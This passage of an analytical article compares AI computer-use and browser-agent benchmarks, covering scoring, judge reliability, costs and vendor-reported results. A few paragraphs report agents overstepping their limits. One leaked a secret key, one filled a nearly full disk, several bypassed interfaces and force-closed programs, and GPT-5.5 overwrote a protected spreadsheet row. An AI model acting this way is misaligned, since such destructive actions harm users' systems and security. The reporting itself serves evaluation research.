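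After the run, final-state checks cover an average of about 27 checkpoints per task, in no fixed order. A model judges the checkpoints that a script can't, such as whether an email suits the situation. These checkpoints make up 11.5% of the total score and never more than half of the score for any one task.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, a user who attended the NeurIPS conference and gave a talk at Stanford asks the agent to claim back the registration fee, flights and hotels. The reimbursement rules are open in a word processor, and the browser has tabs for MailHub, VaultBank and an expense system called ExpenseFlow.

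The agent reads the rules first. By step 9 it has found the account codes, such as 10120 for conference airfare, which it can't guess and will need almost 300 steps later. It then searches the inbox for the conference receipt, two airline itineraries and two Airbnb receipts. The receipt for four nights in Menlo Park lists $1,846.00 for the room, $260.61 in service fees and $247.38 in taxes, and the agent has to pick out the total of $2,353.99.

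ExpenseFlow also requires an employee number and a cost centre, which aren't in the instruction or the emails. The agent finds them at step 139 in a claim the user submitted earlier. At step 249 it filters the bank records by travel and finds four charges to compare with the receipts. It then writes a Python script that puts screenshots of the evidence into three Word documents. At step 290 it starts filling in the form, and at step 492 it submits a claim with five expense lines, the three attachments and an approver.

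The expense claim scored 0.76. The agent had made mistakes with the location for the daily allowance and left a few images out of the attachments. Binary completion counts this as a failure, the same as if the agent had not started the task. Neither score shows whether a colleague could correct the claim in five minutes or the accounts department would reject it after a week.

### Completion and partial scores

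XLANG Lab gave every agent screenshots and up to 500 steps, and ran nearly all the models at their highest reasoning effort.

| Model | Actions per turn | Binary completion | Partial score | Turns per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | one | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | $33.60 |
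| Claude Opus 4.7 | one | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $35.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | one | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | one | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | $2.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | one | 4.6% | 22.1% | 179 | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | one | 2.8% | 21.5% | 174 | $3.80 |

Partial scores for the Opus models and GPT-5.5 lie within six points of each other, while the highest completion rate is more than one and a half times the lowest. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks with 20 equal checkpoints each. Agent A finishes two tasks and passes 7 checkpoints on each of the other eight. Agent B finishes one task and passes 9 checkpoints on each of the other nine. Their partial scores are

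A: (2 × 20 + 8 × 7) / 200 = 48%

B: (1 × 20 + 9 × 9) / 200 = 50.5%

Agent B has the higher partial score, but Agent A finishes twice as many tasks.

Passing the last checkpoint of a task affects the completion rate much more than the partial score. In a set of 108 tasks with 27 equal checkpoints each, passing the final checkpoint of one task raises an agent's partial score by 0.03 percentage points and its completion rate by 0.93 percentage points.

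The same arithmetic shows how far an agent gets on the tasks it doesn't finish. If P is the partial score and C the completion rate, the average score on unfinished tasks is

(P − C) / (1 − C)

GPT-5.5 got 42% of the way through the tasks it didn't finish, and Opus 4.7 with batched actions got 38%, but Opus 4.7 finished more tasks. Opus 4.8 got 43% of the way through its unfinished tasks, about the same as GPT-5.5, so most of its lead comes from finishing more tasks.

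Agents must also be doing very well on some tasks and badly on others. If an agent had a 50% chance of passing each checkpoint regardless of the task, it would pass all 27 less than once in 100 million attempts.

The completion rates are imprecise because there are only 108 tasks. Opus 4.8 finished about eight more tasks than GPT-5.5, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 5 points if the two results are treated as independent. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* page has 1,835 results on individual tasks from eight AI systems, which can be used for a paired comparison.

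### Batched actions and step limits

Batching, which lets a model take several actions per turn, raised Opus 4.7's completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2%, or about five tasks, but barely changed its partial score. Opus 4.8 completed only about two more tasks with batching, but its partial score rose by 5.5 points. Both completion gains are small enough that they could be due to chance, so the case for batching rests partly on how many more actions it fits into the step budget.

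With batching, Opus 4.7 used half as many turns but carried out almost twice as many actions, 597 per task instead of 318. In the runs that XLANG Lab examined in detail, a shortage of steps or time held Opus 4.7 back on 26 tasks, compared with only one for GPT-5.5, which always batches. Batching hardly affected the cost, because Opus 4.7 wrote about 150,000 tokens per task either way.

Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark, lists results at smaller step budgets on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, and they show the same pattern. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.7, with one action per turn, completed 4.6% with 150 steps, 13.0% with 300 and 13.9% with 500. GPT-5.5 therefore completed almost three times as many tasks as Opus 4.7 when the limit was 150 steps, but slightly fewer when it was 500.

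A completed task costs more than the price per attempt in the table, because most attempts fail. Dividing the cost per attempt by the completion rate gives about $350 for Opus 4.8, $185 for Opus 4.7 with batching, $196 for GPT-5.5 and $52 for MiniMax M3. These figures exclude the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. With MiniMax M3, someone would have to check about 22 results to find one success.

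One attempt by Opus 4.8 costs about as much as 1.6 hours of work at $45 an hour. Using the agent would be cheaper than paying a person to do the whole task only if its unfinished work saved them a lot of time.

### Longer tasks and harder tasks

Completion falls sharply on the longest tasks.

| Time a person needs | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
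| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each group is small, so the zeros in the last row are weak evidence on their own. The last two rows together, which cover the 38 longest tasks, are stronger evidence. If GPT-5.5 had finished about 20% of these, as it did with the shorter tasks, it would have completed seven or eight. It completed one, and a result that low would happen by chance only about once in 500 tries.

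Length only partly explains why desktop tasks are hard for models. XLANG Lab found that, among tasks a person can do in under half an hour, the five models it compared averaged a partial score above 70% on only 11% of tasks and below 30% on 44%. By contrast, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had found that success on software tasks depends mainly on how long a person needs to do them.

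One task is to book a hotel room while an advertisement drifts across the page. A person can easily close the advertisement, but an agent works from a screenshot and takes a few seconds to decide where to click, by which time the close button has moved. Better reasoning wouldn't help much, and would make the problem worse if it took longer.

### Code, clicks and missed messages

XLANG Lab had GPT-5.5 classify the main approach in each run, and people checked the labels. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or programming interfaces on 71% of the tasks and mainly through the screen on 5%. Opus 4.7 worked mainly through code on 14% and the screen on 27%, and mixed the two on 47%. The lab's main discussion gives different figures without explaining the discrepancy: 78% code for GPT-5.5, and 37% each for code and the screen for Opus 4.7. In both sets of figures, GPT-5.5 relied on code much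 more often than Opus 4.7.

A purchase-order task shows the risks of each approach. The agent has to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet, following budget rules that a manager posts in a chat channel. The manager then makes an exception for one item, and later raises the hardware budget and changes the approved supplier. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 left the protected row alone but missed a late message approving a Salesforce purchase.

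The lab lists missed information among the main reasons for failures. Agents forget a naming rule from the instruction, don't notice a new message, guess when they should ask, or lose a detail they read 200 steps earlier. The reviewers also found that agents stopped too soon, with work undone or unchecked, in 75 to 83% of runs, depending on the model. Recovering from mistakes and repairing them made up less than 7% of each model's activity.

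The lab concludes that basic control of the interface isn't why agents fail, but its own labels only partly support this. It labeled 20% of GPT-5.5's runs, 46% of Opus 4.7's and 61% of MiniMax M3's as having trouble reading or locating things on the screen. GPT-5.5's low figure may reflect how rarely it uses the screen. The labels overlap and don't identify which problem decided the outcome, but it is hard to dismiss a difficulty that affects almost half of a leading model's runs.

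Agents can also do damage that the score doesn't measure. One published a project's code along with a secret access key. Another noticed that the machine had about 398 megabytes of disk space left but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, filling the disk. GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface on 27 tasks and Opus 4.7 on 45. They forced programs to close on 11 and 12 of those tasks, respectively. A product that blocks such shortcuts may have a lower completion rate with the same model, but customers might still prefer it.

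### One benchmark, several tests

Faults in the benchmark may have caused some failures. In 31 to 43% of runs, depending on the model, the reviewers marked a possible mismatch between the agent's work and what the environment or the scoring had recorded. In a visa task, for example, Opus 4.7 noticed that a bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000, asked the user for a new one, checked it and submitted the application. It still lost points because the scoring script standardised values incorrectly.

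XLANG Lab learned from the unannounced repairs to the first OSWorld and gave each release of OSWorld 2.0 a fixed label covering its tasks, websites, code and machine images. The lab warns that scores are comparable only within one release. The original results come from the June 24, 2026 release. According to Steel.dev, a release dated August 8 changed the tasks and grading.

Even so, the scores that followed come from different tests. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra uses an "offline" subset of August tasks that work without internet access. Anthropic modified the August tasks and their grading for its own runs. The table below combines figures from OpenAI and Snorkel, figures that Steel.dev collected from other developers, and Anthropic's September results as reproduced by Vellum.

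| Model | Who ran it | Tasks and method | Partial score | Binary completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July | before the August release, average of five runs | 70.6% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | the benchmark's creators | August, offline subset | 70.2% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel | release not given | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel | release not given | 77.7% | 44.3% |
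| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, September | August, modified | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, September | August, modified | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, at launch | release not given | 62.6% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel | release not given | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, later | August, offline subset | 65.7% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August, offline subset | 72.6% | not given |
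| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | August, offline subset | 70.5% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | August, offline subset, best of three runs | 69.2% | not given |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | August | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Snorkel | release not given | 69.6% | 39.3% |
| Sai | Simular | release not given | 73.0% | 28.3% |

Claude Opus 5 alone has five partial scores, from 68.3% to 77.7%. Snorkel's leaderboard lists it twice, both times at maximum effort with batched actions, yet the two completion rates differ by about 13 points, or 14 tasks. Different releases would plausibly explain the gap, but the leaderboard doesn't label them.

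The choice of test can easily create an apparent improvement. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, scored 77.9%. That is 7.3 points above Opus 5's first score, which Anthropic published on July 24. In the September results, where both models presumably took the same modified test, the gap is 2.5 points, so about two thirds of the apparent gain came from something other than the model. The older Claude Fable 5's score rose in the same way, from 66.1% to 72.9%.

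The choice of grader adds a smaller uncertainty. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the checkpoints that need a judge, after finding that it agreed with people on 98.5% of decisions from 20 tasks. Three other models agreed on 93 to 95%, and two of them were sometimes stricter than people. Anthropic used Opus 4.8, which was not in that comparison. Since judged checkpoints make up about an eighth of the score, a four-point change in the judge's agreement with people would move the partial score by at most about half a point. Completion is more sensitive to grading errors, because one wrong verdict can make a finished task count as a failure.

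The five results on the August offline subset are the easiest to compare across companies. GPT-6 Astra leads at 72.6%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reports the highest score at any reasoning effort, and Google reports the best of three runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best of three will be about 1.3 points above the mean on average. Astra's 2.4-point lead over Opus 5 is too small to settle which model is better.

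None of those five results includes a completion rate, which would show how often the model finishes a job. Steel.dev lists no score for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Simular's agent Sai has a partial score of 73.0%, slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra's, which a reader could easily mistake for a success rate if it appeared alone. Sai finished 28.25% of the tasks and got about 62% of the way through the rest on average. Its reported cost of $15.70 per task works out to about $56 per finished task, far less than Opus 4.8's $350. That lower cost is a stronger argument for Sai than its partial score, although Simular ran the test itself and also helped create the benchmark.

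Websites that track the benchmark add to the confusion by using different headline figures. Epoch AI charts binary completion, while Steel.dev and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) use partial scores. Yutori's September edition ranks Fable 5.1 above GPT-6 Astra in a single list without mentioning the offline subset or Anthropic's modified tasks.

Agents have still improved since June. Even Snorkel's lower result for Opus 5 is almost 11 points above Opus 4.8's completion rate. In Snorkel's run, MiniMax M3.1 Flash completed 26.9% of tasks, compared with 4.6% for M3. Changes to the tasks may account for some of these gains, but probably not for a nearly sixfold increase.

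### OSWorld-Pro and the steps in between

Both of OSWorld 2.0's scores depend on the machine's final state, so mistakes an agent makes during a task can be hard to see. OSWorld-Pro, which Wang and colleagues at Nvidia released in September 2026, also scores intermediate steps, with 2,814 subgoals across 305 tasks. People spent more than 5,000 hours labelling recorded runs. For each step, they noted which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

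GPT-5.6 Sol does this labelling for new runs. Its verdicts on whether the agent had completed a subgoal matched people's 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% agreement between two people. But with nine subgoals per task and independent errors, about two tasks in five would contain at least one wrong verdict. Errors probably cluster in difficult tasks, which would make the real share lower.

An agent passes a task if it completes every subgoal that was possible. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 77.7%, nearly four times its completion rate on OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks are longer. It needed only 67 steps per task on average. Six Claude and GPT models scored between 74.4% and 77.7%, too close to rank with 305 tasks.

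Clicking is no longer the main difficulty for the strongest models. About 93% of Opus 4.8's clicks advanced a subgoal, compared with 74% of its drags and pointer movements. Only 41% of Opus 4.7's drags and pointer movements did so, which may help explain why it struggled with precise visual work. GPT-5.6 Sol was weaker with the keyboard, with 74% of its keyboard actions being useful, compared with 93% of Opus 5's. These comparisons are less certain than the completion scores because the judge is much worse at recognising progress than finished subgoals.

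Models differ greatly in how soon they give up on an impossible subgoal. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on one, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8, and MiniMax M3 spent 80.7. If a product limits steps or spending, the extra steps can use up the budget for the rest of the job. Opus 5 wastes effort in other ways. In one run, it completed every subgoal but took 59 consecutive steps unrelated to the task.

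The results for MiniMax M3 are the most puzzling. It scored 75.2% on the first OSWorld but only 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro, where 39% of its clicks were useful. Its score fell to 10.1% on tasks that use unfamiliar versions of Linux or a different desktop layout. Wang and colleagues suggest that models see little of these systems in training. The recordings show M3 trying to close a window and missing the button. This could be a weakness of the model, but a harness that converted coordinates wrongly would cause the same misses, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

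## WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web: browser agents on two sets of websites

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on imitation websites because public ones keep changing. Despite this problem, WebVoyager, a benchmark from 2024, tests browser agents on 15 public websites, including Booking.com. A model judges whether the agent completed the task from the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebVoyager became the most widely used test of its kind, and by early 2025 some developers were reporting scores close to 90%.

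*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether browser agents were as good as their reported scores suggested. The researchers, from Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley, had seen enthusiasm for these agents build at an AI conference in December 2024. They recall in a blog post that the developers of Browser Use, an open-source agent, had just announced a score of 89%. The researchers built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, ran six agents on it and had at least two people check every run. OpenAI's Operator scored highest, at 61.3%, and four of the six agents scored about 30%.

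### Six agents checked by hand

The difficulty levels depend on how many steps a person needed. The 83 easy tasks took up to 5 steps, the 143 medium ones took 6 to 10, and the 74 hard ones took at least 11.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 83.1% | 58.0% | 43.2% | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 90.4% | 49.0% | 32.4% | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 60.2% | 25.2% | 8.1% | 30.7% |
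| Browser Use | 55.4% | 26.6% | 8.1% | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 56.6% | 20.3% | 14.9% | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 49.4% | 26.6% | 6.8% | 28.0% |

Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* page gives the breakdown by difficulty for every agent except Operator. Operator's hard score comes from TinyFish's *OpenAI Operator scores 43% on hard web tasks. We scored 81%*. Its medium score is 83 of 143 tasks, calculated by subtracting the 69 easy and 32 hard tasks it completed from its total of 184.

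SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, did as well as the newer Browser Use and Agent-E when all three ran on GPT-4o with a limit of 25 steps. A year of work on harnesses had added nothing measurable to GPT-4o's score, whereas the best harness on OSWorld added 33 points to o3's. The models themselves were improving, with Claude 3.7 scoring almost twice as high as Claude 3.5.

Operator's lead over Claude 3.7 is harder to interpret because Xue and colleagues, to save money, limited Claude 3.7 to 50 steps and turned off its extended thinking. Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots in a run and took up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks. Its lead on hard tasks was 11 points, or eight tasks, with a standard error of about 8 points.

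More than half of Operator's failures (57.7%) involved filters and sorting. For example, when asked for used Mercedes cars from 2004 to 2012, it set the range to 2001 to 2012. It also corrected some of its own mistakes. On a clothing site, it clicked blue instead of black, then switched to black.

### Why WebVoyager's scores were so high

Many WebVoyager tasks don't require an agent to navigate a website. Xue and colleagues built a deliberately naive agent that writes one Google query, opens one of the results and checks whether the answer is there. It solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks. It solved 22% of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks, including about half of the easy ones, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones.

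The way WebVoyager's tasks were written may explain this. A language model generated more tasks from modified examples in an older dataset, Mind2Web, which produced many simple requests. *Aime Browser-USE*, the announcement of an agent that set a WebVoyager record, acknowledges that over 85% of the tasks mainly involve reading information. It attributes the agent's perfect score on Booking.com to repetitive, single-action tasks.

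Searching can't fully explain an 89% score, since an agent that solves 51 of 100 tasks by searching must still pass 38 of the other 49. WebVoyager's model judge probably raised the score too, because it accepts agents' claims as true. For example, when asked for Nissan and Honda cars near Kentwood, Michigan, Browser Use listed Hondas in Wisconsin and California as if they matched.

The judge can explain at most about half of Browser Use's fall from 89% to 30.0%. When Xue and colleagues applied WebVoyager's judging method, using GPT-4o, to Browser Use's runs on the new tasks, it disagreed with people 28.7% of the time. Even if every disagreement had been an undeserved pass, the score would have risen only to 58.7%. The rest of the fall must have other causes, such as harder tasks and the instruction not to use Google, which Xue and colleagues gave all six agents. Their study doesn't separate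 these two effects.

### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

Checking 300 runs by hand is slow, so Xue and colleagues also built a model judge, called WebJudge. It works in three stages, which the Mercedes task can illustrate:

1. A model reads only the task and lists its key points: used cars, Mercedes-Benz, model years 2004 to 2012, and sorting by highest price.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates from 1 to 5 how much it matters to those points. WebJudge keeps the screenshots rated 3 or higher, such as the one that shows the year filter.
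3. The model receives the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, and answers "success" or "failure". The filter starts at 2001, so Operator fails.

The third stage follows strict rules. A filter must match the requested range exactly, and an agent asked for the cheapest item must normally sort by price. An agent that correctly finds the cheapest item by reading two pages of results would fail. Some of the rules closely fit this benchmark. One example of failure in the prompt is a filter set to 2001 to 2012 when the task required 2004 to 2012. WebJudge's agreement with people on these tasks may therefore make it look somewhat more reliable than it is.

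WebJudge grades an agent from its actions and screenshots, as the human reviewers did. It isn't given the agent's final answer, so invented claims in that answer can't affect the verdict. But this also means that a score on Online-Mind2Web mostly measures navigation. An agent asked for an airline's baggage allowance could open the right page, report the wrong weight and still pass.

Xue and colleagues compared WebJudge with three older methods, using human verdicts as the standard.

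| Judge | Evidence it uses | Agreement with GPT-4o | Agreement with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrek | actions and the agent's reasoning | 66.9% | not tested |
| WebVoyager | all screenshots and the final answer | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| Autonomous Evaluation | actions and the last screenshot | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| WebJudge | actions and selected screenshots | 83.6% | 85.7% |

These percentages overstate how good the judges are, because most of the agents failed most of their tasks. SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E, the agents used to test AgentTrek's method, failed about 70% of theirs, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have scored higher than AgentTrek's method. WebJudge is clearly better than that baseline. It also stays reliable on runs of around 80 steps, where the WebVoyager judge has too many screenshots to process and Autonomous Evaluation misses everything before the last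 one.

The method is expensive for long runs because the model must examine every screenshot. Xue and colleagues therefore trained a small model for the second stage, so each run needed only two calls to a large model. Agreement rose slightly to 87.0%, and it was about 86% on the three agents whose runs were not in the training data.

### How 85% agreement can shift a score

A judge's mistakes can cancel out or add up. If F₊ is the share of all tasks that the judge wrongly passes and F₋ the share it wrongly fails, then

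reported score − true score = F₊ − F₋

and the share of wrong verdicts is F₊ + F₋. With 85% agreement, the two kinds of error add up to 15 points. An agent that really completes 60% of its tasks could get a reported score anywhere from 45% to 75%.

Operator's results show how much the direction of a judge's errors matters. WebJudge agreed with people on a similar share of Operator's runs with either model, 81.8% with GPT-4o and 83.7% with o4-mini. But the GPT-4o version wrongly passed about 14% of all tasks and wrongly failed 4%, for a reported score of 71.8%. The o4-mini version wrongly passed about 7% and wrongly failed 10%, for a score of 58.3%. The two scores are 13.5 points apart for the same runs, which human judges scored at 61.3%.

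Errors can also change the distance between agents. With o4-mini, WebJudge passed about 17% of Operator's real failures and failed about 16% of its real successes. If those rates applied to every agent, one with a true success rate of p would get a reported score of

0.84p + 0.17(1 − p)

A weak agent's true score of 30% would become 37%, and a strong agent's 97% would become 82%, reducing the gap between them by about a third.

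In practice, the error rates differ from agent to agent, so no single correction works. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) published WebJudge scores alongside human verdicts from the company Halluminate. According to Steel.dev, Yutori's Navigator scored 78.7% with human reviewers and 64.7% with WebJudge. The two methods also ranked Claude 4.0 and Claude 4.5 in opposite orders. Human reviewers scored Claude 4.0 at 61.0% and Claude 4.5 at 55.0%, while WebJudge put Claude 4.5 almost 12 points ahead.

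### Live sites and copies

The original Mind2Web tasks date from 2023. Xue and colleagues examined 650 of them and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. If this happened at a steady rate over two years, more than a quarter went out of date each year, although an agent can still complete some of the tasks with outdated solutions. Online-Mind2Web includes 167 of the tasks that were still valid, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from a related benchmark and 75 new ones.

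The team promised to replace tasks as they expire with others of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but results from 2025 and 2026 may come from partly different tasks. Browserbase's *Training & evaluating browser agents* gives the example of an expired WebVoyager task to find a hotel in Chennai for December 20, 2023. If each developer quietly drops such tasks instead, they all end up with slightly different tests.

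Live websites also block agents. Xue and colleagues left out sites protected by CAPTCHAs. When TinyFish, a company that sells web agents, later ran all 300 tasks, anti-bot systems still caused 12 of its 40 failures. On the data science site Kaggle, its agent failed when the site blocked it but succeeded later through a different network connection. A customer whose agent runs from another network could get different results with the same model and harness.

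WebArena's self-hosted copies avoid these problems but offer much less variety, because fully copying a modern website takes too much work to do for 136 sites.

Scores on fixed websites, such as WebArena's, can also be unreliable. WebArena's official scripts were too strict, unlike WebVoyager's judge, which was too generous. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), by Lù and colleagues, includes human verdicts on 1,302 runs from five benchmarks. The scripts passed only 54% of the WebArena runs that people considered successful. Claude 3.7 scored 55.1% by human verdict and 30.8% by the scripts.

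Copied websites aren't necessarily easier than live ones, either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web using only screenshots. It scored 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena, even though it could also read the pages' underlying structure there. Differences in tasks and graders probably explain more of this gap than whether the sites are live.

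Some newer tests combine the two approaches. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) describes Navi-Bench v2, which includes real shopping sites where the grader can read the cart directly, something close to a final-state check. GPT-5.4 scored 68.0% on Navi-Bench v2 and 86.0% on Westworld, a set of simulated shops and travel sites. Yutori's model scored highest on both, and Yutori helped create Navi-Bench.

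### Scores in 2026

Agents that people or companies have tested on Online-Mind2Web since the original study score far higher.

| System | Score | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Hark Handoff | 97.7% | human reviewers at Careerflow |
| Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% | the benchmark's authors and Careerflow |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97.0% | Browser Use, with its own model judge |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | OpenAI, method not disclosed |
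| Muse Spark 1.1 | 90.2% | Yutori, following the official guidelines |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.1% | Browserbase, with its own automatic judge |

Careerflow, a data company, became the official human evaluator for Online-Mind2Web in July 2026. Kohli (2026) says in *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web* that more than one reviewer checks each run before a final review. Careerflow charges $3,500 for the full set. OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* lists human and automatic results separately, but people often mix them when quoting scores.

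Some of the scores may not cover the same number of tasks. A single pass/fail run of 300 tasks can't produce 92.8%, because that would be 278.4 tasks, and the figures for Muse Spark 1.1 and Opus 4.8 don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks either. The companies may have averaged several runs or left out some tasks.

The benchmark no longer separates the best agents. Handoff, Navigator n1.5 and Browser Use Cloud completed 293, 292 and 291 tasks. Yutori's own evaluation gave Navigator n1.5 94.5%, which the official reviewers raised to 97.3%, so changing the reviewers affected the score more than switching between these three agents would. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, which evaluated an agent called Blink, says that Blink's self-reported score is perfect.

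Browser Use's results page, *Online-Mind2Web*, calls two of its nine failures impossible for any browser agent. The two tasks were making a meme with a frog and solving a chess puzzle. Blink's result casts doubt on that claim, because Blink must have completed both tasks unless they had been replaced.

Better models are one reason for the rise since 2025, but developers have also adapted their harnesses. Navigator n1.5 can run code on a web page, which its predecessor couldn't, and it scored 18.6 points higher. Müller, in *97% on Online-Mind2Web benchmark. The highest score ever*, describes how Browser Use had Claude Code repeatedly improve its agent and test it on the company's evaluation platform. If those tests used the benchmark's tasks, some of the gain may not carry over to other websites.

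Careerflow's page also lists an agent called ACT-2, which uses GPT-5.4, at 57.3%. The row is probably a copying error, because all four of its numbers match those of the older ACT-1. It is therefore not good evidence that a poor harness lowers GPT-5.4's score by more than 35 points.

Scores on Online-Mind2Web still vary widely among weaker systems. *Avenir-Web* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.7% for its open-source harness in the main configuration and 25.7% with a small open model. Developers need harder tasks to compare the strongest models. Browser Use has its own set of 180 long tasks on live sites, which a model judge scores out of 100. GPT-6.1 Sol leads with 81.3, and GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning ranks last with 31.0. ClawBench has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites. Ecosyste.ms' *ClawBench* page lists a top score of 33.3% in May 2026, when the best agents had almost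 nothing left to gain on Online-Mind2Web.

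## Gemini 2.5 Computer Use: vendors' scores and a common test

People choosing a browser agent usually have to compare scores that companies produced in different ways. On October 7, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro trained mainly to operate web browsers, and also offered scores from a common test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) gives two sets of scores for the same benchmarks. One comes from a leaderboard and the makers' own reports. The other comes from Browserbase, which hosts browsers for AI agents and tested four models under the same setup.

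| Benchmark | Source of scores | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | official leaderboard | 69.0% | not given | not given | 61.3% (Operator) |
| Online-Mind2Web | Browserbase | 65.7% | 55.0% | 61.0% | 44.3% (API model) |
| WebVoyager | self-reported | 88.9% | not given | not given | 87.0% |
| WebVoyager | Browserbase | 79.9% | 71.4% | 69.4% | 61.0% (API model) |

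Gemini scores highest in every row, but its lead over OpenAI depends heavily on the source. The lead is either 7.7 or 21.4 points on Online-Mind2Web, and either 1.9 or 18.9 points on WebVoyager.

Gemini's score on Online-Mind2Web fell from 69.0% to 65.7%, a difference of ten of the 300 tasks and less than one standard error. OpenAI's score fell by 17 points, about four standard errors, so that drop needs an explanation other than chance.

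### Operator and the API model

The two OpenAI scores on Online-Mind2Web are for different systems. Xue and colleagues published the 61.3%, a human-checked result, for Operator, a product that OpenAI ran in its own browser. Browserbase tested the model that OpenAI sold to developers through its API, which lets other software call the model. Those developers had to supply the browser and the rest of the harness.

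An upgrade to Operator doesn't explain the gap, because both scores come from models based on GPT-4o, though not necessarily from the same version. Xue and colleagues published their result in April, before OpenAI (2025) announced in May that Operator would switch to a model based on o3 while the API version stayed on GPT-4o. By October, neither score reflected what Operator's users were getting.

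The step budget isn't a good explanation either. Browserbase allowed 50 steps on Online-Mind2Web, and Operator often took more than 100 screenshots in a run. But *Fara-7B* (2025), which introduces a small browser model from Microsoft, reports 42.9% for OpenAI's API model with 100 steps, averaged over three runs and graded by WebJudge. Operator scored 58.3% with the same grader, about 15 points more than the API model. With human reviewers, the gap is about 17 points.

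The remaining possible explanations are the browser, the prompts, the date and whatever else OpenAI had built into Operator. Both tests of the API model used Browserbase's browsers, so a problem specific to those browsers could have lowered both scores.

Researchers sometimes attribute a score to the wrong system. *MolmoWeb* (2026) lists Operator's 58.3% under the API model's name, in the same row as the API model's own WebVoyager score of 70.9%.

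The 87.0% on WebVoyager that OpenAI reported in *Computer Using Agent* has also been hard to reproduce. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) tested Operator on a revised set of 535 tasks and found a success rate of 68.6%, ranging from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. They had replaced some easy tasks with harder ones and required the agent to use a named website, so the lower score is partly due to a harder test. All five researchers are affiliated with Emergence AI, which makes a competing agent.

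### How Google tested its own model

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) describes the test conditions for the 69.0% and 88.9% scores. Several of these conditions could have affected the scores.

For Online-Mind2Web, Google removed two of Gemini's usual actions, "search" and "navigate", which let it open a search engine or go straight to another address. OSU NLP Group, which runs the leaderboard, requires agents to start from the website given in the task. Removing the actions probably lowered Gemini's score, since a search can sometimes replace a long series of clicks. But it may also have helped a little by keeping Gemini off Google Search, where a CAPTCHA could stop it.

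Google also deleted the sentences in its standard prompt that mentioned these two actions. This probably raised the score slightly, because Gemini might otherwise have wasted turns trying to use them. Google made no other changes for the benchmark. However, it had written the rest of the prompt for its own model, which is an advantage over a prompt shared by several models.

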